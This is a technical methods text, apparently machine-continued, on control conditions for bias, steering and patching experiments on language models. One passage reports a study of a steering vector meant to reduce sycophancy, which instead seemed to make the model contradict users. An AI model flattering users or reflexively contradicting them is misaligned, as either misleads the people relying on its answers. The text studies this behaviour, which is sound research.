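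Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested gender swaps against paraphrases on 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase of one sentence, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference (p = 0.04). Without the paraphrase control, a researcher would have attributed all the changes after the swap to gender.

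The smaller model's result doesn't rule out an effect of gender. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true excess of up to about 3 points. The larger model's excess of 1.4 points is well within that range.

### Matching the size of the change

A paraphrase that rewrites half the prompt is a poor control for an edit to one word. Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical descriptions to different degrees and asked a small Llama model whether the patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens to 14% when it altered 60%. They therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit:

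1. Measure the share of tokens that the intended edit changes.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that preserves the meaning and changes the same share, to within 0.5 percentage points.
3. Report the measured share back to GPT-5.2 and try again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt is close enough, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

For each prompt, they then measured how far the edit and the paraphrase each moved the answer probabilities, and subtracted one from the other. They used a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. For the share of changed answers, they resampled the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's two results together. As with paired questions, pairing the results by prompt removes the effect of some prompts' answers being more easily disturbed by any change.

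The size of the change a paraphrase control measures depends on how the experimenter makes the paraphrases. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reworded the items of a bias benchmark by translating them into another language and back. The median change in score was 0.002 through German, 0.008 through Finnish and 0.010 through Japanese. The change was smallest for German partly because translating through German left 28% of the text fields unchanged. Scoring was deterministic, so none of these changes came from sampling. An intervention that changed the score by 0.005 would therefore appear to have an effect beyond rewording if the control used German, but not if it used Japanese.

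### A medical study re-examined

MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark, suggested that language models react more than human experts do to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with paraphrase controls, using 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama 3.1 models. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. They measured change in five ways, which made 120 tests. They divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 12 to correct for testing four edits on three questions.

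Five of the 120 tests reached significance. Chance alone would produce about 0.5, so the five are probably not all false positives, but they all concern colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The two style edits were hard to match with paraphrases because they rewrote so much of the text. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within the tolerance, and nearly all such edits were style edits. The other paraphrases changed too little, which made it easier for the edits to show a significant effect. This strengthens the finding that uncertain language had no significant effect but weakens the finding about colourful language. According to the paper, the mismatch probably doesn't explain the colourful-language finding, because half of the paraphrases for that edit reached at least 97%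 of the target.

Another, cruder control added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Both style edits had significant effects relative to this control, but the gender edits still did not.

Comparing the edits only with sampling noise would have led to different conclusions. Using ten sampled answers per prompt, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than resampling did. In a second test, which compared the edits with a paraphrase, 12 of those 14 showed no significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on any of five measures. The control may not explain all of that drop, because the second test was also more demanding and used different measures. The first test used only sampled answers, while two of the second test's measures used exact probabilities and the other three used the majority of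 three sampled answers. Yang and colleagues say they can't tell how much each difference contributed.

A null result means little if the test could not have found an effect. As a check, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. The test can therefore detect a very large effect, but this doesn't show that 100 descriptions are enough to detect a small one.

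### Changes that flip no answer

If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes", so counting changed answers misses the effect. But the log-odds of "yes" fall by 1.2, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and edited distributions is 0.021 bits.

Recovering this information from sampled answers would take many samples. Two answers would differ 18.5% of the time with the edit and 9.5% of the time without it, when random token choice is the only cause. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 230 pairs of answers for each comparison.

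*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) had already argued for measuring the distance between predictions when testing whether models' explanations match their reasoning. Yang and colleagues checked the advantage of this approach by simulation. They added random noise of a known size to the models' real log-odds, to represent the effects of the edit and of wording, and counted how often each measure detected the edit. In one typical case, the two divergence measures detected moderate effects almost every time, while the share of changed answers detected them barely more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. Part of that gap arises because the simulation drew the answers at random but calculated the divergences from exact probabilities.

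### A bias with a direction

Divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, but not which way. For that, Yang and colleagues used biographies of professors and nurses. They swapped the gender in each of 4,472 biographies, asked two Qwen3 models which profession the person had, and recorded the log-odds of "professor". They then fitted this equation:

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after a matched paraphrase, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The dataset had equal numbers of men and women, so β is half the difference between the average shifts in the two directions, and any shift common to both cancels out. If swaps to female lowered the log-odds by 0.8 and swaps to male raised them by 0.2, β would be −0.5.

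The estimated shifts in log-odds were −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion one, with p-values far below one in a billion, so making a person female made "professor" less likely. The swap changed only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 and a shift of half a unit rarely reversed an answer. If the model were undecided about a biography, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

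### When the control is as large as the effect

One objection to this approach is that a paraphrase may change the meaning. In one of the medical descriptions, the control for a gender swap turned a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache", which a doctor might read as slightly worse. Yang and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that it makes the control's effect larger and the test stricter, so a null result means that the intervention's effect is indistinguishable from the control's, not that it is absent. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their positive findings, but it does make their null findings weaker evidence against bias.

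A harder problem is that two changes of equal size can have different causes. The paraphrase measures how much a model reacts to that paraphrase's wording, but the model may react more or less to the wording of a gender swap. For example, an unusual synonym may make a sentence less natural, while replacing "he" with "she" does not. If the swap's wording had no effect, all of its 14.9% could be due to gender. One way to find out is to express the gender in several ways, such as a pronoun, a title or a first name, and check whether the same answers change in the same way. Yang and colleagues mention this strategy but instead test whether the average effect exceeds that of rewording.

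The control can also hide a real effect that has a consistent direction. For example, a model might give every applicant a 50% chance of approval. Changing the applicant's race might then raise the log-odds of approval by 1 every time, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 half the time and lowers them by 1 the other half. Both changes produce identical divergences, so the paired test shows no excess, even though only the race change consistently shifts approval in one direction.

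The paper also used DiscrimEval, a set of decisions, such as whether to approve a request, in which only the person's age, race or gender varies. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios, and the three other racial changes raised them by 0.69 to 0.89. None of the 14 demographic changes passed the test against paraphrases, but the tests measured only the size of the change, not its direction. The paper explains that its regression doesn't fit as directly when every group is compared with one reference person. However, the experiment recorded the log-odds after every demographic change and every paraphrase, so a paired test of the signed difference was possible. Without that test, the result doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

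In a replication of Q-Pain, a study of racial bias in pain treatment, the old model GPT-2 Large had significantly different refusal rates for 5 of 28 pairs of demographic groups. For 4 of those 5, a paraphrase also had a significant effect. This alone doesn't show that the racial effect was only sensitivity to wording, because two significant effects can differ greatly in size or direction. Regressions that compared race changes with matched paraphrases in three models provide more direct evidence, and they showed no significant bias against Black or Asian patients.

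### Random directions for steering

The usual control for a steering vector is a random vector of the same length. Raj found that such vectors had almost no effect on multiple-choice scores, and also tested two stricter controls. The first was a vector rebuilt after randomly swapping the "matching" and "opposing" labels of the examples. The second was a random vector adjusted to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. Across 109 steering settings, these controls also had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors.

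Those averages could hide a general disturbance, because the settings included steering both towards and away from each behaviour. If steering made a model more sycophantic regardless of direction, the increase would count as a success when steering towards sycophancy and a failure when steering away from it, and the two would largely cancel.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, looked at one vector in more detail. It was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and they measured its effect as a logit difference. They matched the controls by KL divergence on neutral prompts, since two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. The real vector had an effect of 4.23. They drew 320 controls of each kind:

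| Control direction | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws at least as strong as the real vector | Draws with cosine similarity to it of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt with randomly swapped labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The vector clearly beat the random directions but narrowly missed the study's strict threshold against vectors made with swapped labels. The four swapped-label vectors that beat it all pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with cosine similarities above 0.8, so the swapping had not removed the concept from them. More examples wouldn't necessarily help, because swapping labels at random shrinks the vector's component along the original direction and its total length at the same rate.

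Random directions changed the score by an average of 1.12, which is 26.5% of the real vector's effect of +4.23. If the model responded in proportion to the intervention, the effects of opposite random directions would cancel and the average would be zero, so disturbance alone seems to move this score. Subtracting 1.12 from the vector's effect would still be wrong, because reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90, nearly the opposite of +4.23. A disturbance that had the same effect in both directions would account for only about 0.17, half the sum of these two numbers.

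Beating random directions also doesn't show which concept the vector carries. In a further test, Luo and colleagues steered two models on 64 facts. Each prompt had two versions, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways, which gave four cases. Steering favoured the correct answer in all four when the user was wrong, but made it less likely in three of them when the user was right. These results fit better with a vector that makes the model contradict people than with one that makes it truthful.

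Specificity can also differ between models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested vectors built to make a model perform a task. They scored each direction by its effect as a share of the gain from patching in activations from a correct prompt at every later layer. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, while four other directions of equal length scored at most 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for putting verbs into the past tense scored 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three other structured directions scored 0.61 to 0.67, including the vector for a different task. If the random direction had been the only control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

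Both vectors were also larger than the natural difference between activations on correct and scrambled prompts, by a factor of 26 in Llama and 77 in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues scaled them down to the size of that difference, less than 2% of the patching gain remained.

### Patches from other prompts

Activation patching needs similar controls, because overwriting an activation removes information as well as adding it. In the earlier example, patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" made "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome". A patch from "The Kremlin is in" might produce much of the same increase just by erasing the information that made "Rome" likely.

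*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets out several controls and requires an effect to exceed the relevant ones as well as the unpatched result. Patching a prompt with its own activation checks the software, since the output should not change. Patching from a prompt with the same answer but a different task tests whether the patch transfers only the answer. A random change of equal size shows how much a disturbance of that size affects the output.

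Another control is to patch different components. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the group under study. As a second control, it patches the group's own heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different tokens. It attributes the effect to the group only if the matched patch beats both controls.

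*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies prompts that override a word's usual meaning, used patches from different items of the same kind as controls. In each of five models, the matched patch had a larger effect than any of the 50 controls. If it were no different from the controls, it would rank first among the 51 patches only about 2% of the time in any one model.

An experimenter can also test the same patch on prompts where it should have little effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) patches in an activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly. To pass, the patch must shift the log-odds towards the right answer by more than 1 nat where the constraint applies, and must shift them by no more than 1 nat in either direction where the researchers have removed the constraint. They fixed both limits in advance. A patch that pushed every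 prompt towards the same answer would fail this test, however large its effect.
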